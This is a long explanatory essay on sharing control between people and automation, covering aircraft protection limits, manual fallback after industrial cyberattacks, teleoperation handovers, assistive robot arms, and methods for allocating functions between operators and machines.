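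Hard limits also depend on sensors. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the wing's angle to the air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, and for a moment the captain's pull on the stick had no effect. More than 100 people were hurt. The failure resembled those in the 737 MAX accidents, although the A330 had three sensors and the crew recovered within seconds. This is one of the few cases in this dispute that can be compared with total hours flown. Australian investigators knew of no other like it in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

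When an Airbus's computers detect that their sensors disagree, they remove some of the aircraft's limits and give the pilot more authority. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, after ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic. The pilot flying held the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. A crew used to stall protection may therefore lose it at night, in a storm, with unreliable instruments.

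A power to override also does not help against a person who means harm. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into the French Alps. The ground warnings sounded, but no system on board could act on them. A system like Auto GCAS might have pulled the aircraft up, unless the co-pilot could cancel the recovery.

Accident statistics have not settled whether the limits should be hard or soft. Airbus reports far fewer loss-of-control accidents for the newest generation of airliners and credits their protections. But it includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, in that generation, so the comparison only favours having limits of some kind. The two companies also differ less in practice than their reputations suggest. An Airbus crew can remove the protections by switching off flight computers, and Boeing, which defends the pilot's authority,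 built MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's command.

The strength of the evidence that the pilot is wrong matters more. A limit that the pilot cannot override makes sense if the forbidden state is almost never useful and several independent sensors agree that the aircraft is about to enter it. MCAS did not meet the second condition because it relied on one sensor. Three Mile Island suggests that nuclear plants should similarly prevent operators from stopping emergency cooling until separate measurements show that the core has enough water. Such a lock could be wrong in an accident that nobody foresaw, so the pilot or operator needs a way to override it. The override can be slow and require a second person's agreement when the process allows the time.

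### Running by hand after a cyberattack

An attacker can create an unforeseen situation and may also control what the supervisor sees. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, played back recordings of normal readings while it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. An override button on the same computer is little use against such an attack, so the operator needs a gauge and a manual control that work without that computer.

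On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors in Ukraine, opened circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. According to US government investigators and electricity industry analysts, the companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The attackers had also destroyed the software in devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so the companies had to keep operating partly by hand long afterwards.

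Factories and waterworks have also switched to manual operation after cyberattacks. The aluminium maker Norsk Hydro did so at some of its plants after a ransomware attack in 2019. In 2023 the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, ran a pumping station by hand after hackers disabled its controller.

In December 2025, a cyberattack hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, according to a January 2026 report by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team. Their local controllers could work without remote supervision, so nobody had to run the farms by hand.

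The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three other federal bodies listed manual operation as one of five basic protections in *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (May 2025). They tell operators of critical infrastructure to practise running their systems manually and to test backups and standby systems routinely. In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

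How far a plant can follow this advice depends on its control loops. A person can manage a water tank that takes hours to empty by reading a gauge and turning a valve now and then, but no one could adjust a wind turbine's current thousands of times a second, as its electronics do. For such fast loops, the fallback must be a simpler automatic controller that the attacker cannot reach, or a safe way to shut down. Where manual operation is possible, it also takes many more people. One operator in a control room can open breakers at thirty substations in a few minutes, but closing them by hand takes a crew at each substation, or several hours of driving between them.

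## Sharing and switching control between person and machine

An operator who overrides a machine takes back a whole control loop at once. Often, a person and a machine can instead share control of the loop or take turns controlling it.

### Working together and taking turns

Sheridan and Verplank sorted these arrangements in 1978 by how much of the load the person and the computer each carry. In *shared control*, both work on the task at once. The computer may extend the person's abilities, as a powered arm does when it multiplies the operator's strength, or relieve the person of part of the work, for example by keeping a bucket level while the operator moves it. In *traded control*, they take turns. The computer may back the person up, ready to take over if the person fails, as the F-16's ground-collision system does, or replace the person for a while, as SUPERMAN did whenever it ran the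 program for removing a nut.

Some shared control is so familiar that operators may not think of it as automation. For example, in the better of Pennington's two modes, a computer worked out the joint movements, and Brooks and Sheridan count this as shared control.

Brooks and Sheridan also proposed shared control for an underwater vehicle that drifts while its arm works on a fixed object. A second, lightweight arm would hold on to the object and measure the drift, and the computer would add a correction to each of the operator's commands. If the vehicle drifted 5 centimetres to the left, the computer would move the working hand 5 centimetres to the right. The operator could then work as if the vehicle were still. They worked out the mathematics but did not test the idea.

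### Taking over without a jump

When a person and a machine take turns, control has to pass between them while the equipment is moving. This is simple with a joystick that sets the arm's speed, because the arm continues from its current position and cannot jump to a new one. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot is in much the same situation.

A master-slave arm is harder to take over because the remote arm copies the position of the operator's arm. While a SUPERMAN program ran, the operator's arm stayed in place as the remote arm moved. If copying had simply resumed, the remote arm would have lurched across the workspace to match the position of the operator's arm.

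To avoid this, SUPERMAN lined the two arms up again at the end of a program, which is the reason for its detour in the block-sorting task. In an emergency there is no time for a detour. Brooks and Sheridan considered making the operator's arm follow the remote arm throughout, but some of the movements were too complicated for a person's hand to follow. So at the moment of takeover the computer recorded the difference between the two arms and added it to the operator's commands. For each joint,

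remote angle = operator's angle + offset.

Suppose the remote wrist is at 70 degrees and the operator's is at 10. The offset is 60 degrees, and the remote wrist stays where it is when the operator takes over. But the two hands now point in different directions, so a push that feels forward to the operator may move the remote hand at an angle. Brooks and Sheridan cite a finding by the French engineer Jean Vertut that operators could compensate for a rotation of 30 degrees but did much worse once it exceeded 45.

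SUPERMAN therefore removed the offset gradually. If it shrinks by 10 degrees a second,

offset after t seconds = 60 − 10t.

The offset falls to 45 degrees after 1.5 seconds, to 30 after 3 seconds and to zero after 6. Meanwhile, if the operator holds still, the remote wrist turns 10 degrees a second, and the operator has to move their own wrist to stop it. Removing the offset faster makes this unwanted movement worse, but removing it more slowly leaves the operator working with misaligned hands for longer. The computer could not determine how much accuracy an emergency would require, so it started removing the offset at a fixed rate, which the operator could increase by holding down a button.

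Process plants have a simpler version of the same problem. If an operator has opened a valve to 40 per cent by hand and the automatic controller calculates that it should be at 70 per cent, switching to automatic would make the valve jump. Engineers prevent this by starting the controller's calculation from the valve's present position, a method called bumpless transfer.

### The takeover experiments

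Brooks and Sheridan tested takeovers with two people. They first adjusted the speed at which the offset shrank until both people were comfortable with it. Then each person watched the remote arm move a pen along a random path. If the pen entered a marked circle, the person had to take control, steer around an imaginary wall to a target as quickly and accurately as possible, and hold the pen still there for ten seconds. Each person did this three times with a joystick and three times with the master-slave arm and its shrinking offset.

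Both people were about two seconds faster on average with the master-slave arm. They also generally kept closer to the best path and finished nearer the target. One person strayed about 18 centimetres from the path with the joystick, which Brooks and Sheridan attributed partly to reaction time.

The joystick was at a disadvantage, though, because it had no dead zone, a small range around the centre where moving the stick has no effect. The pen therefore tended to creep when people tried to hold it still. After Brooks and Sheridan added a dead zone, some of the unsteadiness disappeared. The two-second difference is also a rough estimate, based on only two people and three runs in each mode. Both people were watching for the pen to enter the circle, so the experiment tested how to transfer control to an alert operator, not whether a bored supervisor would have noticed the emergency.

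The two people preferred the master-slave arm but also wanted the joystick. When the arms are in very different positions, an operator could begin with the joystick, which the mismatch does not affect, and switch to the master-slave arm once the arms are better aligned.

### Making the change noticeable

The remote arm should not jump during a takeover, but the operator should still notice that control has switched. Brooks and Sheridan recommended signalling the switch through sight, hearing and touch at once, in case the operator misses one. SUPERMAN gave the operator's arm a small jerk whenever control returned to it. For shared control, however, Brooks and Sheridan recommended an interface so natural that operators forget about it, because signalling every contribution from the computer would constantly distract them.

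The way an operator gives commands can also make it easier to resume a task. In *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992) studied a cockpit task that is automated only some of the time. They tested whether pilots would return to manual control more smoothly with direct manipulation, which means acting on the objects in a display instead of describing them in commands. Their results supported this, but direct manipulation sometimes interfered with another manual task people were doing at the same time.

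### Averaging two commands

When a person and a computer both send commands to the same motor, the system needs a rule for combining them. A common one is a weighted average,

**u = a × (human input) + (1 − a) × (machine input),**

where u is the command that the motor receives and a is the person's share, between 0 and 1. If a is 1, control is manual, and if a is 0, it is automatic. Robotics researchers call this blending. As Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) explain in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, many systems increase the machine's share as the computer becomes more confident that it has guessed the person's goal.

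Blending works well when the person's goal and the machine's are nearly the same. For instance, if a person with a tremor is guiding an arm towards a cup, averaging their commands with a steady command from the machine reduces the shaking. But averaging can produce a bad command even when both original commands are good.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle and has to pass at least 2 metres to one side of its centre. The person steers to pass 3 metres to the left, and the machine steers to pass 3 metres to the right. Either would be safe. Counting left as negative, the vehicle aims for

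u = a × (−3) + (1 − a) × 3 = 3 − 6a.

With equal shares, the steering commands cancel out and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. If the person has 70 per cent of the control, the vehicle aims 1.2 metres to the left and still hits it. The vehicle gets past only if the person's share is above 5/6 or below 1/6, when either the person or the machine has nearly all the control anyway.

More confidence about the goal does not necessarily help, because the person and the machine may agree on the destination and differ only on the route. Averaging is safe when every command between the two inputs is also safe. If the computer first works out that the person is going left, it can plan its own path on that side, say 2.5 metres from the centre. Any average of that path and the person's path at 3 metres then clears the obstacle. The system can also follow one of the two plans completely,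 which replaces shared control with traded control.

Designers can also avoid conflicting commands by having the person and the computer control different parts of the movement. In the bucket example, the operator decides where the bucket goes and the computer keeps it level.

### Forces on the steering wheel

Another form of shared control is haptic, or touch-based, shared control, in which the person and the machine both push on the steering wheel or stick. A motor turns the wheel to follow the path the computer has calculated, and the vehicle responds to the wheel's actual position. The driver can feel what the machine is doing and either go along with it or push harder against it.

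If the driver and the motor push equally hard in opposite directions, the wheel stays in the middle and the vehicle hits the obstacle. But the driver feels the resistance immediately and can overpower it or give way. If software blends the two inputs instead, the driver's wheel could turn freely to the left while the vehicle carries on straight.

Forces can also mark places where a machine should not go. Niemeyer and colleagues mention a French remote arm for nuclear work, developed by Vertut and Philippe Coiffet, whose computer could create virtual walls. The operator feels resistance when moving the arm against such a wall.

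Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, tested a steering wheel with a motor that applied forces to help the driver steer, using eleven people in a driving simulator. With the motor's help, people followed their lane at least 30 per cent more accurately. In another experiment, they needed to look at the road 29 per cent less. The forces therefore left them some attention for other things while they kept their hands on the wheel and stayed in the control loop.

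A motor can push on the steering wheel all the time or only when the driver is going wrong. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) compared the two in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, a simulator study with 32 drivers. Both kinds of guidance prevented large errors. Drivers kept closer to the middle of the lane with continuous guidance, and preferred it to guidance that began only when they were half a metre off. But when the experimenters unexpectedly switched the guidance off, only the drivers who had been using continuous guidance steered differently, presumably because they had adjusted to the motor's help. A driver can therefore come to depend on the automation even with both hands on the wheel, though in this study the effect soon passed.

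### Who decides when to switch

In traded control, either the person or the machine can decide when to change over. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, distinguish who starts the automation from who ends it. A driver decides when to switch cruise control on and off. A driver also starts an automatic parking system, but can let it finish and stop by itself. The F-16's collision-avoidance system normally starts and stops itself.

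A person can be left to switch off the automation only if they can easily tell when it has reached its limits. Otherwise, Goodrich and Boer recommend that the system have a limited, clearly understood job and show clearly when it has stopped. Their example is adaptive cruise control, which slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. The driver has to recognise when traffic is slowing too sharply for the system and take over the braking.

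A system can also suggest a switch of control or force one. A collision warning suggests that the driver brake, while automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself. A suggestion leaves the decision with the person but takes time, so it is a poor choice when only two seconds are left.

An operator who decides when to switch control knows a change is coming. But deciding takes attention, and a busy operator may leave the automation as it is, as Kirlik's pilots did. A machine that decides can act when the operator is overloaded or inattentive, but it may surprise them, and it can switch back and forth too often. For example, if a computer takes over whenever a vehicle is more than a metre off course and hands back control as soon as it is within a metre, control could change hands several times in a few seconds when the vehicle is near that distance. A designer can reduce this by setting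 a lower threshold for handing back control, such as 30 centimetres.

Switching can also help a supervisor stay alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), again with people who monitored an automatic engine task while doing two other tasks by hand. After 40 minutes, some had to do the engine task themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. This group noticed significantly more failures afterwards than before, which suggests that a short period of manual control can counteract the poor monitoring that automation causes.

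In one group everybody got the task back at the same time, and in another only those who had been monitoring badly did. Both groups improved. A simple schedule could therefore be enough, and a designer may not need a computer that measures the operator's attention. A schedule is also more predictable for the operator, and it avoids a risk of switching based on performance. Someone may be monitoring badly because they are overloaded, and giving them another task would make this worse.

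The sessions after the manual spell lasted only about 40 minutes in total, so it is uncertain how often a supervisor would need such practice over months of work. The benefit also depends on a task that a person can safely do by hand for ten minutes. That is reasonable for monitoring engines or flying in clear weather, but impossible for a control loop too fast for a person.

### Robot arms for people with disabilities

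A robot arm on a wheelchair can let people who cannot use their own arms eat or pick things up without a carer. Directing every movement of the arm themselves is often slow. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) attributes this to the controls available to people with motor impairments, which carry little information, pick up a lot of unwanted movement and are tiring to use. Someone may have only a chin joystick or a sip-and-puff tube to control an arm with six or seven joints.

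Automation can make up for some of the controls a user lacks. Eye movements, for example, have two dimensions, while a robotic arm moves in three. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) proposes letting the user choose an object or a goal by looking at it, and automating the sequence of movements. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, left more of the steering to the user. Their computer adjusted which combination of movements the controls produced, so that a few inputs could control the whole arm. Twenty-four people with limited use of their arms tested this in 81 trials of an everyday task, using three kinds of input device, and completed the task in most trials with each device.

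The evidence is mixed on whether such users want as much automation as possible, as Premise 3 suggests they would because it saves them effort. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or in a fully automatic mode. The automatic mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. This was a small pilot study with a separate group for each mode, so differences between the people may explain the result. The study's length makes it less likely that manual control was more satisfying only because it was more fun at first.

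People's preference for control over robots that feed them is less clear than later accounts suggest. Collier and colleagues write that participants in a feeding study tended to prefer modes that took more effort but left them more in control. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues reported a weaker finding, that users with mobility impairments did not prefer a partly autonomous feeding robot to one with little autonomy. This is evidence against assuming that people want more automation, but it does not show that they want less.

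People sometimes keep control even after trying a more efficient alternative. In another study that Collier and colleagues cite, users could adjust how their commands and the robot's were combined. They chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even though they had tried it. People's preferences also seem to depend on how well the robot predicts what they want and how complicated the task seems to them.

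Collier and colleagues think these choices reflect a *sense of agency*, the feeling that one's own actions are what change things. They tested this with 24 people from a broad population, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to objects on a table. The computer blended the direction each person chose with the straight-line direction to the object. The joystick still set the speed, so the arm stopped whenever the person let go. As the computer's share of the steering rose, performance improved but the sense of agency fell.

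The improvement in performance is not surprising, because Collier and colleagues measured it by the length of the arm's path, and the computer always had the correct target and took the straightest route. In a kitchen, where the computer would have to infer whether someone wanted the cup or the plate, more automation might improve performance less and frustrate people more. The loss of agency is more interesting, because it occurred even though the robot was helping people reach the right object and they could stop it at any moment.

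According to one theory, people lose their sense of agency when the result of an action differs noticeably from what they expected. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. Suppose the person's and the robot's commands are equally strong and 60 degrees apart. If they share control equally, the arm moves 30 degrees away from the person's direction. The angle falls to about 14 degrees if the person's share rises to three quarters, and grows to about 46 degrees if it drops to one quarter. A robot could calculate this angle continuously and reduce its own share when the angle became too large. The angle would be misleading for someone with a tremor, though, because the robot might be doing what they want when it departs from their hand movement.

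Some users are happy to leave most of the work to the robot. Participants in *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) seemed relaxed while a robot acted on its own, and many talked to it. They stepped in only when necessary, and all felt confident about safety by the end. A small exploratory study with wheelchair users gave early support for using the method with people who have disabilities.

How much control people want also depends on the risk of the task. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, a 2025 study of household robots, people rated four levels of autonomy and ranked the robots for different tasks. For risky tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they had a significantly stronger preference for robots that gave priority to the user's control.

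People's sense of agency also depended on whether someone else had programmed or was operating the robot. Users largely kept their sense of agency when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it then acted on its own. Someone who cannot easily steer a robot arm may therefore still feel in control of it by teaching it what to do, if that is easy enough to do without an engineer.

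## How to choose the balance

A designer who rejects both purely manual and purely automatic control still has to decide which functions a person performs and which a machine performs. Human factors specialists call this function allocation. They have proposed many methods for it since 1951, and trying them on one job shows which decisions each method can settle.

Suppose a chemical plant has a hundred cooling pumps. Each needs a daily check for a failing bearing, which makes a pump vibrate and run hot. If a bearing seems to be failing, the plant has to stop the pump so a mechanic can inspect it. On an average day, one pump has a fault. An experienced operator could walk round and listen to the pumps, sensors and a computer could check them, or the operator and the computer could divide the work.

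### Fitts's list

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) set out a research plan for American air traffic control. To help decide which work to give to machines, it listed what people and the machines of the time each did better.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
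| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Taken literally, the list is a method for assigning each function to whichever side is better at it. For the pumps, its entries conflict. Recognising the sound of a worn bearing is perceiving a pattern, which favours the operator, but listening to a hundred pumps every day is routine work, which favours the machine. The list includes no method for weighing one entry against another. Several entries are also out of date. Sensors detect vibrations that nobody could hear, computers recognise many kinds of pattern better than people do, and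 machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning.

Fitts and colleagues expected their list to become outdated, because nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They also named considerations that it leaves out, including cost, training and the loss of unused skills. Training was a problem in many control centres, for example, because they had installed new flight-tracking boards that kept assistants from seeing what the controllers were doing. The assistants therefore learned little on the job, and the authorities might have to open special schools for controllers.

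Their strongest advice, that machines should monitor people because they thought people were poor monitors, conflicts with supervisory control. For instance, checking equipment should prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with people keeping the traffic moving and mainly automatic equipment guarding against collisions. The F-16's ground-collision system follows the same pattern. In the chemical plant, the operator would do the rounds, and an automatic cut-out would stop any pump that became dangerously hot.

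Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes two other traditional methods. *Leftover allocation* automates whatever engineers can automate and gives people the rest, the practice Bainbridge criticised. *Economic allocation* assigns each task to whichever is cheaper, machine or person, so the plant would compare the price of the sensors with the operator's wages. Neither method accounts for what the remaining job is like for the person doing it.

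### Jordan's objection

Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that the facts in Fitts's list were correct but that comparing people with machines was a mistake. To compare them, a designer has to describe the work in terms that apply to both, such as speed, force and accuracy. Once the designer has described a function that precisely, engineers can usually build a machine that does it better than a person. Designers who rely on the comparison therefore tend to give machines every function they can describe in these terms.

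Fitts had noticed the same difficulty. He wrote in 1962 that a mathematical model of how a person performs a function should allow engineers to build a device that performs it at least as well. By then he considered his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". One defence of the list is that it also credits people with abilities that nobody could then describe mechanically, such as judgement, but this defence gets weaker whenever engineers automate one of them.

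Jordan wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while the machines of his day were consistent but inflexible. According to Inagaki, Sheridan agreed that designers should keep the list's facts about people and machines but stop comparing the two. He added that applying the list requires data about the particular situation, which mostly do not exist.

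Complementarity means combining the strengths of the sensors and the operator instead of comparing how many bad bearings each finds. The sensors could monitor every pump day and night, and the operator could investigate odd readings and perhaps discover that a loose pipe bracket is causing the vibration. This seems sensible, but the designer must still decide how far to trust the sensors and whether the operator should check every alarm.

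In *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991) applied the idea to expert systems and concluded that people must make the final decision in matters of life and death. One of their examples was the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. They blamed misplaced faith in automation and instruments too complex to use under stress. But the ship's captain did make the final decision, so the example is poor support for their conclusion and better support for making information easier to understand.

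Their design advice is more useful. They recommend allocating functions early, alongside the technical specification, and then considering the resulting jobs and organisation. If the designer allocates functions one at a time, each decision may be reasonable but the resulting job may still be bad. For example, an operator who only acknowledges pump alarms gets little practice at recognising a bad bearing.

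### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank published their ten-level scale when people commonly spoke of systems as either automated or not. Inagaki gives a simplified version from Sheridan's later work. Applied to the pumps, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the operator does everything.
2. The computer lists all the possible actions, such as slowing the pump, stopping it or leaving it running.
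3. It narrows the list to a few actions.
4. It recommends one action, for instance stopping pump 12.
5. It stops pump 12 if the operator approves.
6. It stops pump 12 unless the operator vetoes this within a set time.
7. It stops pump 12 and then always informs the operator.
8. It stops pump 12 and informs the operator only if asked.
9. It stops pump 12, and its program determines whether to inform the operator.
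10. It does everything and ignores the operator.

If the operator does nothing, a failing pump keeps running at level 5, whereas at level 6 the computer can stop a sound one. The better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm and how likely the operator is to be busy elsewhere.

SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, uses the scale to argue that keeping an operator in the loop is a matter of degree. It places the decision aids then appearing at air traffic controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5. Inagaki puts the collision-warning system in airliners at level 4. This system issues instructions to climb or descend, which the pilots should begin to follow within five seconds, but it cannot move the aircraft itself. Airbus has since introduced an autopilot function that can fly the manoeuvre.

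Critics have complained that the scale does not help designers choose a level. Sheridan replied in his textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original report's scale was never intended to do so. A designer can use the scale to describe ten versions of the pump system but needs another method to choose between them.

### Four functions, each with its own level

A single level can also hide important differences. A computer might collect all the readings automatically but leave every decision to the operator. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore proposes choosing a level separately for each of four functions. The aviation examples in the table come from Inagaki.

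| Function | For the pumps | In an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measuring vibration and temperature | Holding back the engine-fire bell during the most critical part of take-off |
| Analysing it | Estimating how likely a bearing is to fail | Colouring high ground red, amber or green on the display |
| Choosing an action | Recommending that pump 12 should stop | Telling the pilots to climb |
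| Carrying it out | Closing the valves and stopping the motor | Moving the controls |

Parasuraman and colleagues also described how to use the model. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each function and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. Then the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful its mistakes could be, changes the levels if necessary and goes through the questions again. For risky decisions, they advised against highly automating the choice of action, even if a computer collects and analyses the information.

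An American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows why it helps to separate the functions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how the crew typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, and the crew selected the first one. It was near Bogotá, behind them, and the aircraft turned towards it. When the ground alarm sounded, the pilots applied full thrust, but the speed brakes they had extended earlier were still out. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 159 people died.

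Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brakes could have prevented the crash, because a pilot would hardly ever want full thrust and speed brakes together. The aircraft could have benefited from more automation in carrying out what the pilots intended. But the crew had also relied too readily on the computer's list when choosing a beacon. Calling the whole aircraft "too automated" or "not automated enough" would miss one of these problems.

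Choosing an action also requires a value judgement, which analysing data does not. A computer can estimate a 3 per cent chance of bearing failure from evidence about bearings alone. To recommend stopping the pump, it also needs an assumption about how bad a breakdown is compared with a needless stop. A plant manager might disagree with that assumption, and it may change from week to week, for instance when the spare pumps are out of service.

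The model's ten levels for each of four functions give 10,000 combinations. Most are absurd, but the model does not rank the sensible ones, so choosing among them still takes a great deal of judgement.

### Who does what, or how they work together

Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that designers should concentrate on making machines good "team players" that coordinate with people, instead of asking who does what. They said all these methods assume that a machine can take over a function while the rest of the work stays the same, an assumption they called the substitution myth. When the plant installs sensors, for example, the operator stops listening to pumps and takes on new tasks, such as interpreting graphs and noticing broken sensors.

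Critics of function allocation are right that automation changes people's work, but its defenders largely agree. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 2000 that automation changes human activity and can create new demands for coordination. Half a century earlier, Fitts and colleagues had warned that pilots might lose manual skill by relying on the autopilot. Gavan Lintern, a human factors researcher, replied to the critics that nobody who wants to work with engineers can abandon function allocation, because an engineer has to know whether to buy a motorised valve or a handwheel. Sheridan objected that nobody had yet usefully defined cooperation between people and machines.

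Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argued in 2018 that levels of automation describe how work is divided between person and machine but give little information about how the two depend on each other. In their alternative, *interdependence analysis*, the designer breaks a job into small steps and asks of each one whether the person or the machine can do it alone, how reliably, and whether help from the other would be necessary or useful.

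In the pump example, the computer can measure vibration without help but cannot reliably tell a worn bearing from a loose bracket. The operator can help by inspecting the pump, but must also be able to see the readings behind an alarm, predict when the computer will stop a pump, and delay the stop. The analysis therefore gives specific requirements for the display and controls, which a level of automation does not. Johnson's group used this approach for a humanoid robot that came second in the 2015 finals of a US defence agency's robotics competition. This shows that engineers can use the method, but not that it produced a better robot than another method would have.

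Johnson and his co-authors published their argument in a journal issue devoted to the dispute. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* presents the issue as a response to vehicle makers who were automating faster than research could keep up. David Kaber opened the issue by questioning the assumptions behind the types and levels of automation. Mica Endsley and Christopher Wickens defended them, and Wickens could cite the trade-off he and Onnasch had found between routine performance and recovery from failures. A coarse scale can predict a trend like that without being detailed enough to design a control panel.

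### Calculating the cost of mistakes

For the narrower decision of whether a person or a machine should detect failures, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a calculation. It needs the probability of a fault, the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes, and each candidate's rates of missed faults and false alarms. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

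**expected cost per check = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F,**

where p is the probability of a fault, m the proportion of faults missed and M the cost of missing one. Similarly, f is the proportion of sound pumps that raise a false alarm, and F is the cost of each false alarm.

Suppose 1 per cent of checks involve a faulty pump, and missing the fault costs 1,000. The operator misses 10 per cent of faults and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of sound pumps. The machine misses 1 per cent of faults but raises false alarms on 5 per cent of sound pumps. A false alarm might cost 10 if a mechanic can dismiss it with a quick test, or 50 if the mechanic has to open the pump.

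| | Missed faults | False alarms at 10 each | Total | False alarms at 50 each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1.00 | 0.10 | **1.10** | 0.50 | **1.50** |
| Machine | 0.10 | 0.50 | **0.60** | 2.48 | **2.58** |

Automating the check lowers the expected cost of missed faults by 0.90 per check but adds an average of 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0396 false alarms. The machine and the operator are therefore equally good when a false alarm costs 0.90 ÷ 0.0396, or about 23. The plant should automate the check if a false alarm costs less than this, and keep the operator if it costs more.

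The balance also depends on how often faults occur. If only one check in 1,000 involved a fault, and a false alarm cost 10, the operator would cost 0.20 per check and the machine 0.51. Almost all the machine's cost would come from false alarms. If a plant improves its bearings, its alarm system might therefore no longer be worth having unless someone makes the alarms less sensitive.

These answers are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. If the operator missed 5 per cent of faults instead of 10, the operator and the machine would be almost exactly level at the lower false-alarm cost. Few plant managers know their operators' miss rate that precisely, especially when faults are rare.

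### What the calculation leaves out

The table compares the operator with the machine but leaves out the option of using both. Suppose the operator examines only the pumps that the machine flags, and the plant stops a pump only if both find a fault. If their mistakes are independent, they miss 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9 per cent, of faults, and the plant stops only 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 per cent, of sound pumps.

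When a false alarm costs 50, this arrangement costs 1.11 per check, which is less than either the operator or the machine alone. The operator also examines only about six pumps a day instead of a hundred. But when a false alarm costs 10, the arrangement costs 1.09, almost twice as much as the machine alone, because the operator dismisses some of the real alarms. Adding a person to check the machine can therefore make the system better or worse, depending on the costs.

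Sorkin and Woods (1985), cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, found that the best alarm threshold for a machine working alone may not be the best for the machine and a person together. If a person will weed out false alarms with little effort, designers can make the machine more sensitive, even though it will then raise more of them.

In practice the mistakes may not be independent. A worn sensor mount could mislead both the computer and an operator who looks at the computer's graph. The miss rates also depend on the operator's other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This happened to both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not overcome it. A miss rate measured while the operator had nothing else to do would therefore be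 too low for a busy control room.

An average also treats one disaster as equivalent to many small losses. If a seized pump could release poisonous gas, the managers might reasonably accept a higher average loss to make that outcome rarer. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value for this reason among others. Expected value also leaves out any fault that nobody has thought of, as a calculation of entropy does.

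### How operators choose for themselves

Operators often decide when to use the automation, whatever the designer intends. Kirlik used a model to explain some of their choices by the time it takes to engage an autopilot. John Lee and Neville Moray studied another influence, trust, in experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues summarise.

People ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day on three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and switch easily between the two. One subsystem failed from time to time. After each session, people rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

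Operators' use of the automation depended on how much they trusted it compared with how confident they were in themselves. An operator who trusts a controller moderately may still use it if they think they would do worse themselves, while one who is very confident in their own skill may avoid even a controller they trust.

Some people consistently favoured manual control and others the automation, and they rarely changed a subsystem's setting within a session, even after a failure. This fits poorly with the idea that operators continually weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in their own manual control. Switching was easy, so a long engagement time cannot explain why they rarely did it. People may weigh the two once and then keep to their choice out of habit.

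Dzindolet and colleagues distinguish *misuse* (relying on automation too much) from *disuse* (relying on it too little). They tested both with about 200 photographs of army terrain, each shown for three quarters of a second. Half the photographs contained a soldier, who was sometimes well camouflaged. A computer aid reported whether it had found a soldier.

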